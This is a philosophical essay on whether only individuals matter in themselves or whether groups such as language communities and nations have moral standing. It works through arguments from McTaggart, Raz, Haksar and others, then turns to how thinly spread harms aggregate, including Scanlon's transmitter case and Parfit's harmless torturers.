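# Do only individuals matter in themselves? Collective harms and the moral standing of groups

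## What does it mean to say that only individuals matter inherently?

Value individualism is the view that only individuals matter for their own sake, and that a nation, a church or a language community matters because of what it does for individuals. Value collectivists hold that some groups also matter in themselves, whatever they do for their members. The two sides disagree about how to understand collective harms, which people describe as befalling a whole group or population, such as the death of a language, the conquest of a country or the destruction of a people. Much of the modern literature grew out of disputes over minority rights. In *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, Hartney (1991) was responding to claims that Canadians were making on behalf of Quebec and of aboriginal peoples. Newman (2013) observed in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening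 Theory* that legal instruments in many places had since come to include more and more rights that seem to belong to groups.

Suppose a language has only 1,000 speakers. They use it with each other every day, but their children are learning only the language of the surrounding country. In seventy or eighty years nobody will speak it. No one has banned the language, and no one is dying early. Many people will still think that something bad is happening, but they can mean quite different things by that.

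People who say that the death of a language is bad may mean that its speakers lose out, each in their own way. A grandmother cannot tell her grandchildren the stories she grew up with. A poet will run out of readers. A man who jokes best in the language will spend his last years among people who cannot follow him. On this account, the badness of the language's death consists entirely of such individual losses.

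Or they may mean that the speakers are losing something that none of them had alone. A language is a shared good, which means that a person can enjoy it only if others do too. The last speaker still knows every word but has nobody to talk to. Even so, the speakers are the ones who had this good and who lose it.

Or they may mean that the language community itself is losing its existence. The community is older than any of its present members and has a history of its own. Someone who sees the case this way may believe that a harm would remain even if the change left no speaker or descendant worse off.

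Only this last thought requires that a group matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* entry uses pronouns to mark the difference for rights. A right that a group holds as a single entity is "its" right. A right that several people hold together, and none holds separately, is "their" right, and it rests on their moral standing. The same distinction applies to losses. "The community has lost its language" can be about the community or about the people in it, and in ordinary speech people rarely have to choose between the two.

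### Standing, value and the two positions

A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it or owe it something. Most people think a dog has moral standing and its basket doesn't, although someone who burns the basket may well wrong the dog or its owner.

A thing has inherent value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else that is good. Philosophers also use "intrinsic" for "inherent", and they disagree about how strictly to take the word. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) gives the example of someone who thinks that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it. On a looser usage this goodness counts as intrinsic, but on a strict usage it does not, because it depends on a relation between the pleasure and something else. Hurka prefers the looser usage but thinks the choice makes no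 substantive difference, since a philosopher can state any claim in either vocabulary. The looser usage is convenient in arguments about groups because it lets one say that a friendship is good in itself while granting that it is good only as part of the friends' lives.

Something can have inherent value without having standing. A person might think a mathematical proof beautiful, and good in itself, without supposing that anyone could wrong it. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, builds on this difference by separating entities that are ends in themselves, which he calls sacred, from things that are merely intrinsically good. He holds that a group's activities can sometimes be good in themselves, and that a group can even be sacred in a derivative way, but that the ultimate justification of its rights still depends on the interests of individuals. A value collectivist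 can therefore make the modest claim that the survival of some group is good in itself, or the bolder claim that the group has standing and that others can wrong it.

The best-known statement of the individualist side is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's humanistic principle. In *Right-Based Moralities* (1984), later a chapter of his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that whatever makes anything good or bad derives ultimately from "its contribution, actual or possible, to human life and its quality". Raz presented this as a condition that a moral theory must meet, and many different theories meet it. A utilitarian who adds up happiness can accept it, and so can someone who believes in rights that no amount of happiness can override. The principle doesn't imply that all human lives have equal value, or even that all have some value. It requires only that differences in the value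 of lives, if there are any, come from the quality of those lives.

Hartney supplied the terms for the dispute about groups, value-individualism and value-collectivism. Value-individualism is the view that only the lives of individual people have ultimate value, so any value a group has comes from what it contributes to those lives. Value-collectivism is the view that a group can have value independently of any such contribution. Something has ultimate value, in this sense, if the explanation of its value ends with the thing itself. Miodrag Jovanović, a legal theorist who defends value-collectivism, defines it in nearly the same way, as the view that collective entities can have inherent value that does not depend on what they add to their members' well-being.

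Newman, reviewing Jovanović's book, argues that a group can have interests of its own without having inherent value. His example is a linguistic minority that wants control of its own schools. For most members, control means extra work, and few of them want it for its own sake. But it helps the community flourish over the long run, which indirectly helps the members because their lives are bound up with the community. Newman concludes that the interest is primarily and irreducibly the community's, even if the community has no ultimate value. A value individualist can agree with nearly all of this, since "irreducibly" here concerns whose interest it is in the first place and leaves open why the interest deserves anyone's concern.

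He makes a parallel point about rights. A journalist has a right to keep her sources secret mainly because of the public's interest in the free flow of information, rather than any special interest of her own. The company that employs her has the same right for the same reason. Since a group, like a person, can hold a right for the sake of others, we can infer little about whether a people or a trade union matters for its own sake from the fact that a constitution gives it a right.

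### Claims that go by similar names

The word "individualism" has several meanings. *Individualism* (Bishop, 2019) distinguishes individualist ways of thinking about ethical values, economic theory, the methods of social science, government policy and personal behaviour, and a person can hold any one of these without the others. Five claims in particular get confused with value individualism.

The crudest argument for value individualism is that groups cannot matter because only individuals exist. Some critics of group rights argue along these lines, but value individualism does not need so strong a premise. A value individualist can accept that groups exist, and that a football club can remain the same club after losing all its players and officials over thirty years. Existing does not by itself give something moral standing, since glaciers exist too and few people think that one can wrong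 a glacier. A value individualist could even accept that facts about individuals depend on facts about the social networks around them, rather than the reverse, and still hold that only the individuals matter inherently.

The claim that social scientists must explain social facts by individual choices is also separate, because it concerns explanation rather than value. Someone who explains a bank run or a civil war by institutions and structures may still think that what is bad about them is the ruin of depositors and the deaths of villagers. The two claims are easy to confuse because moral argument, too, is often about whole populations. An author in Oxford Public Philosophy, writing about ecological ethics, points out that when we ask for the primary units of moral analysis, we may be asking which beings are the most basic or which are the most helpful to think with in a given context.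 The answers can differ. A health minister who compares regions, for example, is thinking with groups, but she can do so without deciding that a region has moral standing.

Value individualism does not imply selfishness either, though the term can mislead. *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism* uses it for the claim that each person has reason to pursue his or her own well-being, which is a thesis about reasons for action. The thesis about groups concerns what is worth caring about, not how much of the caring each of us should do. The classical utilitarians located all value in the lives of individuals, but they denied, as Macklem and Gardner (2006) point out in *Value, Interest, and Well-Being*, that a person's interests are especially that person's concern. A utilitarian who gives her savings to strangers is acting on a rather demanding form of value individualism.

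A value individualist need not treat shared goods, such as a tolerant society or a common culture, as mere means. Raz used the name "moral individualism" for the view that accepts the humanistic principle but denies that any collective good has intrinsic value. He rejected this view in *Right-Based Moralities* as it appeared in the book (Raz 1986), arguing that collective goods are intrinsically valuable and that a person's autonomy depends on them, because autonomy requires acceptable options as well as a right to choose. Hartney added a note to avoid confusion between his own "value-individualism" and Raz's "moral individualism". Raz accepts the humanistic principle, so he is a value individualist in the sense that matters for groups, even though he rejects what he calls moral individualism. These positions are consistent if "what a group does for individuals" includes being part of a good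 life as well as being a cause of one.

The philosopher James Rachels used the same label, "moral individualism", for another idea. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, describes it as the view that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on his or her group memberships. Rachels rejected the belief that belonging to the human species gives a being a higher moral status than any animal. He argued that if it is wrong to do something to a human because of certain characteristics the human has, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that shares them. McMahan accepts most of this but allows that some relations, such as being someone's parent, give the people in them special reasons.

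Their opponents include Carl Cohen, who held that a severely disabled human belongs to the moral community because human beings are a kind of creature with moral capacities. Cohen can also be a value individualist. On his view, membership of the species gives the disabled human moral standing, but the species itself need not have any. Conversely, someone could hold that a people matters in itself and also that we should judge each of its members by his or her own characteristics alone.

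### Who the individuals are

Raz wrote about human life, while Bentham, two centuries earlier, wrote about all beings that can feel. Macklem and Gardner think the philosophically radical step is to say that lives and their quality are ultimately all that matter. They consider it a small further question for philosophy, though one of great practical importance, whether only human lives count. McTaggart (1908), in *The Individualism of Value*, held that only conscious beings and their states have value. He added that a conscious being need not know that its state has value, so on his view a contented cat would count. McMahan makes a similar point about moral status. If an animal turned out, through a genetic accident, to be self-conscious and autonomous, he argues, most people would grant it a higher status than other animals, perhaps one like our own.

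Future people also belong on the list. Raz's principle covers possible as well as actual contributions to human life. An individualist who ignored future people would miss much of what is at stake in the case of the dying language, since most of the people who will never learn it are not yet born. It is harder to say whether the dead belong. If a speaker who died in 1950 had an interest in the survival of her language, then its disappearance sets back an individual's interests even now. Philosophers dispute whether the dead can have interests, and value individualism is compatible with either view.

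The more beings count as individuals, the more of a collective harm an individualist can account for. But the view would become empty if a nation could count as an individual too. McTaggart's criterion guards against this because a nation would count only if the nation itself were conscious, and Jovanović's case for value collectivism does not rest on that claim.

### Kinds of group

A crowd, a company and a nation are all groups, and hardly anyone thinks that all three could have moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two similar ways of sorting groups. Peter French, who wrote on the moral responsibility of corporations, distinguished aggregates, such as the people at a bus stop or all middle-income earners, from conglomerates, such as the Red Cross and the US Congress, which have an internal structure, offices, rules and procedures for reaching decisions. Newman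 distinguishes sets from collectivities. A set becomes a different set whenever someone joins or leaves, while a collectivity stays the same when its membership changes. For both writers, any claim about a mere aggregate or set of people can be reduced to claims about the people in it.

Peoples and cultures fit French's scheme badly. They have no head office or agreed procedure for making decisions, and it is often unclear who belongs. Even so, people commonly think of them as lasting through the generations. Most people think the Poles remained a nation through the long periods when they had no independent state. Some philosophers try to explain this unity by how the members see themselves. Michael McDonald, for example, holds that individuals form a group for moral purposes when they share an understanding that they are bound to one another.

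The 1,000 speakers could be a group of any of these sorts. They are at least a set of people who know a certain grammar and vocabulary. If they think of themselves as one people, they are that too. If they have founded a language council with a chair and a budget, they also have an organised group, perhaps even a group agent that forms and acts on its own aims. The council might close while the language thrives, or keep meeting after the last native speaker has died. Hartney noted that a group can end because its members die or because they stop belonging to it. Since the moral implications of the two are so different, he warned against likening the end of a group to the death of a person. The language community in the example is ending in the second, gentler way.

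Writers who grant standing to groups disagree about which ones deserve it. French gave companies a full place in the moral community, with rights and responsibilities. Jovanović excludes companies and trade unions, which he regards as created by law. He reserves collective rights for groups that exist before the law recognises them, namely national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. An argument that refutes French's view may therefore fail against Jovanović's, and vice versa. Value individualism is more vulnerable in this respect, because a single group that matters in itself would refute it.

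### Holding everything else fixed

Real cases settle little, because harm to a group and harm to its members nearly always occur together. One can separate them by holding fixed everything that matters to individuals and asking whether any wrong remains. Two possible histories of the same population could differ in what becomes of the group but be alike in how well each person's life goes, in the goods that people share, and in whether anyone suffers coercion, deceit or contempt. If different children are born in the two histories, they would have to fare equally well.

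In one history, the 1,000 speakers of the language teach it to their children, and it survives. In the other, they switch to the neighbouring language, gladly and knowing what they are doing. They translate their songs and stories, their conversation is as rich as before, and no grandchild feels cut off from a grandparent. A value individualist has to say that neither history is worse than the other. Someone who still thinks the second is worse, after honestly imagining all this, is making a judgement that value individualism cannot explain.

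The test helps correct arguments that stop too early. McDonald imagines minority children who would do better as individuals if they assimilated, although their assimilation might cause their linguistic group to die out. Teaching them in the minority language, he suggests, may then benefit the group rather than the children. Hartney asks whether this means that the group has an interest beyond the combined interests of its members, or only that what is good for some members is bad for others, since the children's parents and neighbours also have a stake in the school. The example is consistent with both readings. To separate them, one would have to suppose that the parents and neighbours were no worse off either, and see whether the objection to assimilation survives.

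"Everything that matters to individuals" has to include more than well-being. A person can be wronged without ending up worse off, as when someone reads her diary and puts it back. It also has to include more than the sum of the interests people actually have. Macklem and Gardner argue this using the example of James Joyce, who wrote the famously obscure *Finnegans Wake* when he could have written a sequel to his popular *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The sequel would have served far more readers, but Macklem and Gardner think Joyce may have been justified because the difficult book has value beyond the interests of its actual readers. It could enrich the life of someone able to meet its demands, even if few such people exist. This is consistent with humanism, because the book's value still lies in what it could add to an individual's life. Similarly, an epic that the last speakers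 of the language no longer care for may still be worth something as a possible part of somebody's life, and its loss would not be evidence that the language community matters in itself.

Suppose that something bad does remain after all these allowances. That would count against value individualism, but it would support value collectivism only if what remains concerns the group. The bad thing might instead be the loss of a language that has worth in itself, as an intricate thing that took centuries to make. A person can mourn a language as others mourn a demolished cathedral, without believing that anyone has wronged the community of speakers.

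A verdict that nothing remains is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test assumes that we can change how the group fares while leaving its members as they were, and that may be impossible. Wiland lists several ways in which the well-being of a group could relate to that of its members. Group well-being may not exist, or it may be independent of the members' well-being. It may also be a function of theirs, or one may be a part of the other, and in those last two cases we can also ask which depends on which. Only if the two are independent can we cleanly change one without changing the other. If the speakers' lives go well partly because their community is flourishing, then the second history, in which the community fades and every life goes just as well as before, may be impossible.

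## Why think that groups have no inherent moral standing?

Imagined histories of a dying language cannot settle the dispute by themselves, because a community's fortunes may be inseparable from its members' lives. Individualists also argue more generally that groups are not conscious, that groups are nothing more than their members, that we may replace a group in a way that we may not replace a person, and that it is dangerous to believe that groups have inherent moral standing. These arguments vary in strength, and the most obvious one is probably the weakest.

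### Groups are not conscious

McTaggart held that only conscious beings and their states have value in themselves, and that a society is neither. It follows that a society can be good only as a means. He wrote that worshipping a crocodile makes more sense than worshipping the State, because the crocodile is at least conscious, while the State has the same kind of value as a sewage pipe.

McTaggart believed that everything that exists forms a single unity, which is as real as its parts, but he denied that this unity has any value of its own. We can say that one town is more drunken than another, although a town cannot get drunk. We mean that its inhabitants drink more, in total or on average. Likewise, he thought, when we call a whole good, we can only be talking about the value of its parts.

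Love is a harder case, because it seems to exist between people rather than in either of them. If A and B love each other, McTaggart counts two goods, one in A and one in B, and treats the relation between them as something separate. The relation cannot be a state of A alone, since then it would not connect A with B, and it cannot be a single state that they share, since two minds cannot have the same state. By his first premise, then, the relation has no value. He also concludes that A's state and B's state are together worth exactly the sum of what each is worth. In his view, two things can be worth more in combination than apart only if they are in the same mind.

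Someone convinced that a friendship is itself good may take all this as a reason to doubt the premise. McTaggart had no proof of the premise, and he thought that nobody could prove or disprove a judgement about ultimate value. He appealed instead to the opinions of philosophers, who nearly always name pleasure, virtue or self-realisation when they try to say what is good. All of these belong to conscious beings.

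McTaggart's contemporary G. E. Moore disagreed. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. McTaggart replied that a person's mere knowledge that the beautiful world exists, or that it could, may have a little value, and that the example should exclude such knowledge. He was certain that no value remained without that knowledge, but admitted that he could not argue for this any more than Moore could argue for the opposite.

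The disagreement over value may therefore be a stalemate, but even if Moore is right, groups do not gain moral standing, since no one could wrong an empty landscape. To deny groups standing, an individualist needs just the narrower premise that only a conscious being can be wronged or owed something. The usual reason is that things can go well or badly from a conscious being's own point of view. Rust that ruins a bridge is bad only for the people who use or love the bridge. A group's members each have a point of view, but the group itself seems to have none. George Rainbolt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that groups "do not themselves feel anything".

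Not everyone accepts even the narrower premise. Graham (2001), in *The moral significance of collective entities*, argues that a group's lack of sentience does not rule out moral concern for it, and that the group's purpose may make such concern appropriate. He objects that attempts to limit the moral realm to individuals rely heavily on prior intuitions. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* defends the idea that groups have well-being and rejects current formulations of the consciousness requirement. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, describes a standard view on which groups can deserve blame, because they can act as moral agents, but have no moral rights, because they are not sentient. She argues that the best case for blaming groups casts doubt on the claim that they have no rights.

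Graham fairly objects that the premise rests on an intuition. But having a purpose, unlike having a point of view, seems a poor basis for moral standing. A corkscrew has a purpose but doesn't matter in itself. A hospital's purpose is more important, so we care whether it closes, but that concern seems to be for its patients.

Some philosophers contest the other premise, that groups are not conscious, in the case of organised groups, but this matters less here than one might expect. McTaggart considered the theory that the whole universe is a person who contains all other persons. He argued that even then, the smaller persons would still have value of their own. If the universe-person contained *x* finite minds, there would be *x* + 1 minds to take into account. By the same reasoning, a conscious nation of five million people would be one more individual that matters in itself, alongside the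 five million who would still matter in themselves.

### Groups are nothing over and above their members

Many people give a shorter argument. In *Collective Rights?*, Narveson (1991) defended a form of individualism and was inclined to deny that there are any collective rights, writing that only individuals can "literally engage in reasoning and deliberation". In *Collective Responsibility*, Narveson (2002) held that individuals are the basic bearers of responsibility "because that is all there are". Applied to standing, the argument would be that a group is nothing over and above its members, that whatever is nothing over and above its members has no standing of its own, and that groups therefore have none.

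On one reading, a group is "nothing over and above" its members if it depends wholly on them, so that nothing about the group could be different unless something about them, or about how they are related, were different too. Philosophers call this supervenience. It is hard to deny, at least if we count past members as well as present ones, but a group can still have properties that its members lack. Two hundred people can surround a building, although none of them can do so alone. A company can be 150 years old when its oldest employee is 64. Newman accepts that groups supervene on their members, on the relationships between them and on their beliefs about those relationships, but denies that we can reduce a group's existence or actions to those of individual members.

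People also depend completely on their parts. A human being consists of cells, none of which feels fear or love. If such dependence ruled out moral standing, no person would have it.

The phrase may instead mean that every truth about a group is shorthand for truths about its members taken one by one. This would support the conclusion much better, and it fits the drunken town, but it does not seem to hold for all groups. Peter French, a writer on corporate responsibility, argued that if the Gulf Oil Corporation has polluted a place and has a duty to clean it up, we cannot fully divide that duty among the people who work for it. A clerk who joined last week may have no such duty, although the company has a large one. Narveson answers that claims about group responsibility need analysis, and that it is reasonable to hold individuals responsible in proportion to what they contributed.

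If French is right, the company has a debt that none of its employees has. But this does not show that anyone could wrong the company, just as a crowd does not gain moral standing by surrounding a building. To have standing, a group would need properties of the right kind, and Narveson's remark about reasoning and deliberation suggests that groups lack them. His argument is then about minds rather than about what exists, like McTaggart's but with reasoning in place of consciousness. This makes it more vulnerable, because a court or a company board at least appears to reason. Narveson was more cautious than some who say that only individuals exist, and he insisted that his individualism leaves room for group rights in some reasonable senses of the term.

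Other critics doubt that there is any fact about which groups exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the worry that ethnic and cultural groups shift, lack clear boundaries and contain other groups, so that a law granting rights to a group may itself create the group or fix its boundaries. The speakers of a valley's dialect, for example, belong to a regional language community, which is part of a larger one. If all three groups have standing, it is unclear whether the death of the dialect is one loss or three. But things that matter often have unclear boundaries. People disagree about when a human life begins, but few conclude from this that human beings do not matter.

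### We may replace a group

Haksar begins with how we may treat persons. Suppose a hospital could let a gloomy patient die and arrange for the birth of a child who would have a happier life. Most people would think this wrong, even if it increased the total good in the world. In Haksar's terms, the patient is sacred, or an end in itself, so no one may replace the patient with a merely potential being, even to promote more good. Haksar then argues that only something with an irreducible consciousness can be sacred in this primary sense. Groups have no such consciousness, unless perhaps one regards them as unitary beings. They therefore lack this protection in their own right, and when we decide whether to keep, change or replace a group, we may consider how good its activities are.

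The argument is persuasive about choirs. If a mediocre choir disbands so that its members can start a better one, the founder may be hurt and a few singers may miss the old repertoire, but it would be strange to say that the choir itself has a complaint. It is also fairly easy to see why consciousness might make the difference. When the patient dies, somebody else gains and nobody can justify the loss to the patient afterwards, whereas the singers are still there after the choir disbands and may be the ones who gain.

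Haksar's argument is in one way better than McTaggart's, because it is directly about standing. It also allows that things without minds may be good in themselves, so Moore's beautiful world need not refute it. McTaggart's account does not explain what is wrong with replacing the patient. If value comes in separate amounts in separate minds, replacing an unhappy person with a happy one looks like an improvement, and something else has to explain why we may not do it. Some utilitarians would go further and say that persons are replaceable in principle, if this really increases happiness. They cannot use Haksar's test to distinguish persons from groups, because on their view both fail it.

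It is also less clear how the test applies to the groups collectivists care about most. Suppose planners could dissolve a small nation and, over two generations, form a new one with livelier arts and happier citizens. Most people would be appalled, in large part because the planners would be manipulating people and making their grandchildren strangers to them. If we try to remove these effects on people from the example, we meet the same difficulty as with the two histories of the dying language.

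Many people are reluctant to see old cathedrals replaced, so reluctance to replace something does not show that it has moral standing. Our feelings about replacing nations are therefore weak evidence for collectivism, and our willingness to replace choirs is only slightly stronger evidence for individualism. The individualist argument depends mostly on Haksar's premise that only a unified consciousness can qualify for protection against being replaced.

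### The danger to members

The last of the four arguments is moral. If a group matters in itself, its interests count in addition to those of its members and can outweigh them if they are weighty enough. It could then be justifiable to harm people for the sake of their group even when no individual benefits. But nothing could justify that, so groups do not matter in themselves. Preda describes the worry behind this argument in *Group rights and shared interests*: if groups are irreducible objects of moral concern, "their interests might trump those of their members".

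Newman sees this danger in the work of Miodrag Jovanović, who defends value collectivism. Jovanović would settle conflicts between group rights and individual rights by proportionality, a test many courts use to decide whether a restriction on a right is excessive for its aim. Newman objects that a group's right could then override an individual's whenever the restriction passed the test. This would trouble anyone who thinks individual rights should set limits on such weighing. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a different fear, that members would have no standing on matters where the group has it, so their separate wishes would not count at all.

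Some critics object only to the effects of believing that groups matter in themselves, arguing that rulers who think this of the nation will treat its citizens badly. This may well be true, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. Newman calls Jovanović's theory "self-threatening", meaning that putting it forward may undermine the conditions that would make it true. Governments discussing the United Nations declaration on indigenous peoples have already worried that collective rights may take away from individual ones, and they might recognise fewer collective rights if people came to think that these rest on value collectivism. Newman grants that this does not make the theory untrue, but he thinks it is a reason to prefer a less alarming theory that would justify the same rights.

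The argument about justified sacrifice is more serious, because its conclusion does follow from its premises. The collectivist's best reply is that a group can have standing without taking priority over individuals. Most people who think a mouse has standing also think a child's life comes first. A collectivist could similarly hold that a people's interests count only within the limits that individual rights set. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this is a common view of self-determination. It adds that individual rights also conflict with one another, and nobody takes that as a reason to abandon them.

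Individualists also have to deal with sacrifice. McTaggart thought that people ought sometimes to sacrifice themselves for society, as long as other individuals gain more than those making the sacrifice lose. On Joseph Raz's account of collective rights, the interests of many people can add up to a right that none of them would have alone, and some critics fear that this lets a large group's interests override those of outsiders. So the special danger in collectivism is that some people may lose out for nobody's benefit.

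The reply therefore has a drawback. If a people's interests must always give way to even the most trivial interests of any member, its standing will matter only when nothing else is at stake. If its interests sometimes take priority, someone will sometimes bear a burden that helps no person, now or later. That may be tolerable when the burden is small. Many people would pay slightly more tax to save a species of beetle that no one will ever see, and they do not think this leads to tyranny. The danger argument is strong against collectivists who rank a people equal to or above its members, but more modest collectivists can answer it. The hardest cases are cultural groups that restrict their own members, who did not choose to join and cannot easily leave.

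Newman would avoid the problem differently. He holds that a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests, and that a group may not disregard the well-being of outsiders. This protects individuals and still lets groups have interests of their own, but it does so by giving up value collectivism.

### What makes individuals matter?

These arguments start from the premise that individuals matter. Individualists who explain why usually point to some feature of individuals, which leaves open whether only individuals have it.

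Rovane (2006), in *Why do individuals matter?*, raises this problem for a conception of the person that she associates with the Enlightenment, on which individual human beings and rationality are both morally important. The two seem to belong together, because human beings need rational capacities to converse, criticise one another and make promises. But Rovane argues that several human beings could together form one "group person", and that a single human being could contain several persons, like Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. She thinks milder versions are familiar, since people who work closely together achieve some of the unity of a single person, and people with certain dissociative disorders may have more than one such centre of unity.

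A partnership of five lawyers can pool what its members know, notice when a new decision contradicts an earlier one, and keep the partnership's promises, including some that most of them voted against. Together, they may show more rational unity than an impulsive man who forgets his promises and contradicts himself. If he matters because he is rational, it is hard to see why the partnership does not. Rovane (2014) adds that rational unity is always a product of effort and will, not simply a gift of nature, whether in a group, a whole human life or part of one.

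Her later argument is against Christian List and Philip Pettit, who think that group agents are real but that only individuals matter for their own sake. She calls this combination unstable. It would be if they thought that rational agency is what makes someone matter. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes their individualism as the view that something is good only if it is good for human beings or other sentient creatures, so a partnership that reasons well but feels nothing is not a counterexample.

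Individualists have other reasons to base moral standing on sentience or consciousness rather than rationality. Newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities matter, and so do dogs, even though a board of directors reasons better than any of them. But consciousness alone does not explain why a person has claims that a dog lacks, such as a claim that others keep their promises to her. One could say that consciousness gives a being standing and rationality adds to what others owe it. On that view, the partnership would have no standing, because it would be rational but not conscious.

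This answer is not available to anyone who thinks, as Kantians often do, that reason alone gives persons their special worth. If Rovane is right about group persons, such a Kantian must either accept that some groups could have that worth too or explain why reasoning should count only when it happens in one individual's mind.

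## Can individualists explain harms that are spread thinly across many people?

Even if only conscious individuals matter in themselves, some losses seem too large for any individual to have suffered. Suppose that a fault in a government tax website wastes one hour for each of 10 million people. Together they lose about 1,140 years, or about fourteen 80-year lifetimes, yet nobody loses more than an hour. We might say that the country has lost 1,140 years, and a value collectivist could mean this literally.

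A value individualist will say instead that 10 million people have each lost an hour and there is no further loss. But this doesn't settle how bad the fault is or what we should give up to prevent it, and individualists disagree about both.

### Adding up and comparing one by one

Suppose the engineer on duty can prevent the fault only by ignoring a colleague having a heart attack, who would live another 40 years if helped. If we add up losses without restriction and count an hour of anyone's time equally, the engineer should prevent the fault, because 1,140 years is more than 28 times 40. The conclusion is the same even if an hour spent on a tax form is only a tenth as bad as an hour lost from the end of one's life, because the total is still equivalent to 114 years.

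Most people would find this conclusion appalling. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes a similar case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that will last another hour. His injury will not get worse if we wait. If 10 million people are watching, they would miss about 285 years of football in total. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many are watching.

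Scanlon's reason comes from contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry explains that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so we have to compare their complaints one by one. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain of missing at most a quarter of an hour of the match. A viewer can't add that millions of others will miss it too, because their loss doesn't happen to her. By the same reasoning, the engineer should help the colleague.

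Contractualists often say that this respects what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. I may reasonably accept pain today for my own pleasure tomorrow, but the viewers' pleasure does nothing to make up for Jones's pain.

*Separate people have independent value*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we respect people as separate persons by aggregating. Someone who wants either fudge or chocolate may stop wanting one after getting the other, because either would satisfy the same desire for something sweet. But if we care about each of five people separately, we will want all five to live, and saving five will matter more to us than saving one. The essay contrasts Aggregating Amy, who wants every person to flourish, with Generic Jim, who wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible and so stops caring about anyone's suffering once he finds somebody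 worse off. On this account, Amy's concern for totals comes from her concern for the people.

This is a good answer to the charge that anyone who adds up benefits must think of people as mere containers for happiness. It is less persuasive about Jones, because we could care separately about every viewer's enjoyment and still think that no amount of it would justify leaving him in agony. Jim is also easier to criticize than contractualists, who consider everyone's complaints and not only those of the worst off.

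Still, contractualists have trouble with numbers. In a case from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Because all six have the same complaint, that they will drown, contractualism may seem to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some contractualists reply that a coin toss would be right if there were one swimmer on each rock, and that tossing a coin when one rock holds five treats the other four as if they were not there. Each of the four can object to that on his or her own behalf.

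This reply works only when the complaints are equally strong. Derek Parfit imagined that Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless we act. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has more to lose than anyone else, so if we compare complaints one by one, we should give her the 40 years. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false, since we could instead give a million people five more years each. The website example raises the same problem if the engineer could prevent the fault by giving up just a weekend. A lost weekend is worse than a lost hour, but it seems absurd to let 10 million people lose an hour each to spare one engineer a weekend of work.

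Many philosophers therefore look for a middle view. Bourguignon and Mossé's *How to Count Sore Throats* discusses a case in which we can save either one person from death or 1,000 people from full-body paralysis, and it seems we should save the 1,000. Defenders of "limited aggregation" allow smaller claims to add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. On such a view, 10 million lost hours might outweigh a lost weekend but not a lost life.

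This fits most people's judgements about the website, but it has odd results in other cases. Suppose one death counts for as much as ten severe illnesses, and ten severe illnesses count for as much as 1,000 mild ones, but mild illnesses are too slight to count against a death. We should then save one person from death rather than cure a second group of 1,001 people with mild illnesses. Now suppose ten severely ill people join each side. Some theorists think we should then help the second group instead, because its ten severe illnesses balance the death and its 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the ten severe ones in the first group. The person we would have saved then dies because the same number of equally ill people joined both groups.

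Bourguignon and Mossé argue that this verdict conflicts with another common judgement. If we can save only one of two people, many of us think we should toss a coin, even if saving the second would also cure somebody's sore throat. They think this is because each of the two has a claim to a fair 50% chance of living, which is far too important to give up for a sore throat. If that is right, one extra mild illness should not decide the matter either.

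Every known theory of aggregation has awkward consequences, then, but this is no reason to believe in a further victim. If we said that the country is harmed as well, we would only have another loss to weigh against the colleague's death.

### When no one seems to cause the harm

Harm can also be spread thinly among the people who cause it. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) describes a version of Parfit's "harmless torturers" in which a thousand people each turn a dial that slightly increases the current running through a victim. The victim ends up in terrible pain, but no single turn makes a difference that he can feel.

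This case differs from the tax website, where the harm to each victim was small. It also differs from a case in which each torturer causes a slight pain that the victim can feel. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) is about people who inflict small but perceptible harms of this kind on each of many victims. Someone who rejects aggregation may doubt that such harms add up to anything serious. But the man attached to the thousand dials has as strong a complaint as anyone could have, and the puzzle is whom he should complain about.

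The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls the puzzle "the Problem of Collective Harm". The phrase could mislead here because "collective" refers to how people cause the harm, which may affect only one person.

One answer is that some of the turns must make a difference, since a thousand of them together do. Suppose the victim can distinguish ten levels of pain above none. On average, then, every hundredth turn moves him up a level. A torturer who doesn't know where the levels begin has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a tenth of the pain, so the expected harm of each turn is a thousandth of the total, the same as if every turn added an equal share of the pain.

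Not everyone accepts that there must be such levels. Perhaps large increases in current make the pain worse, but no small increase ever does. Kahn allows for this, though she notes that it is controversial. She counts such cases among "essentially aggregative" harms, which result from many acts that nobody intentionally coordinated. Their badness exceeds the sum of the wrongful harms that we can attribute to the acts one by one. All the excess badness can still be in the lives of individual victims. The parts being summed are acts rather than people, so the excess need not mean that a group has value beyond that of its members.

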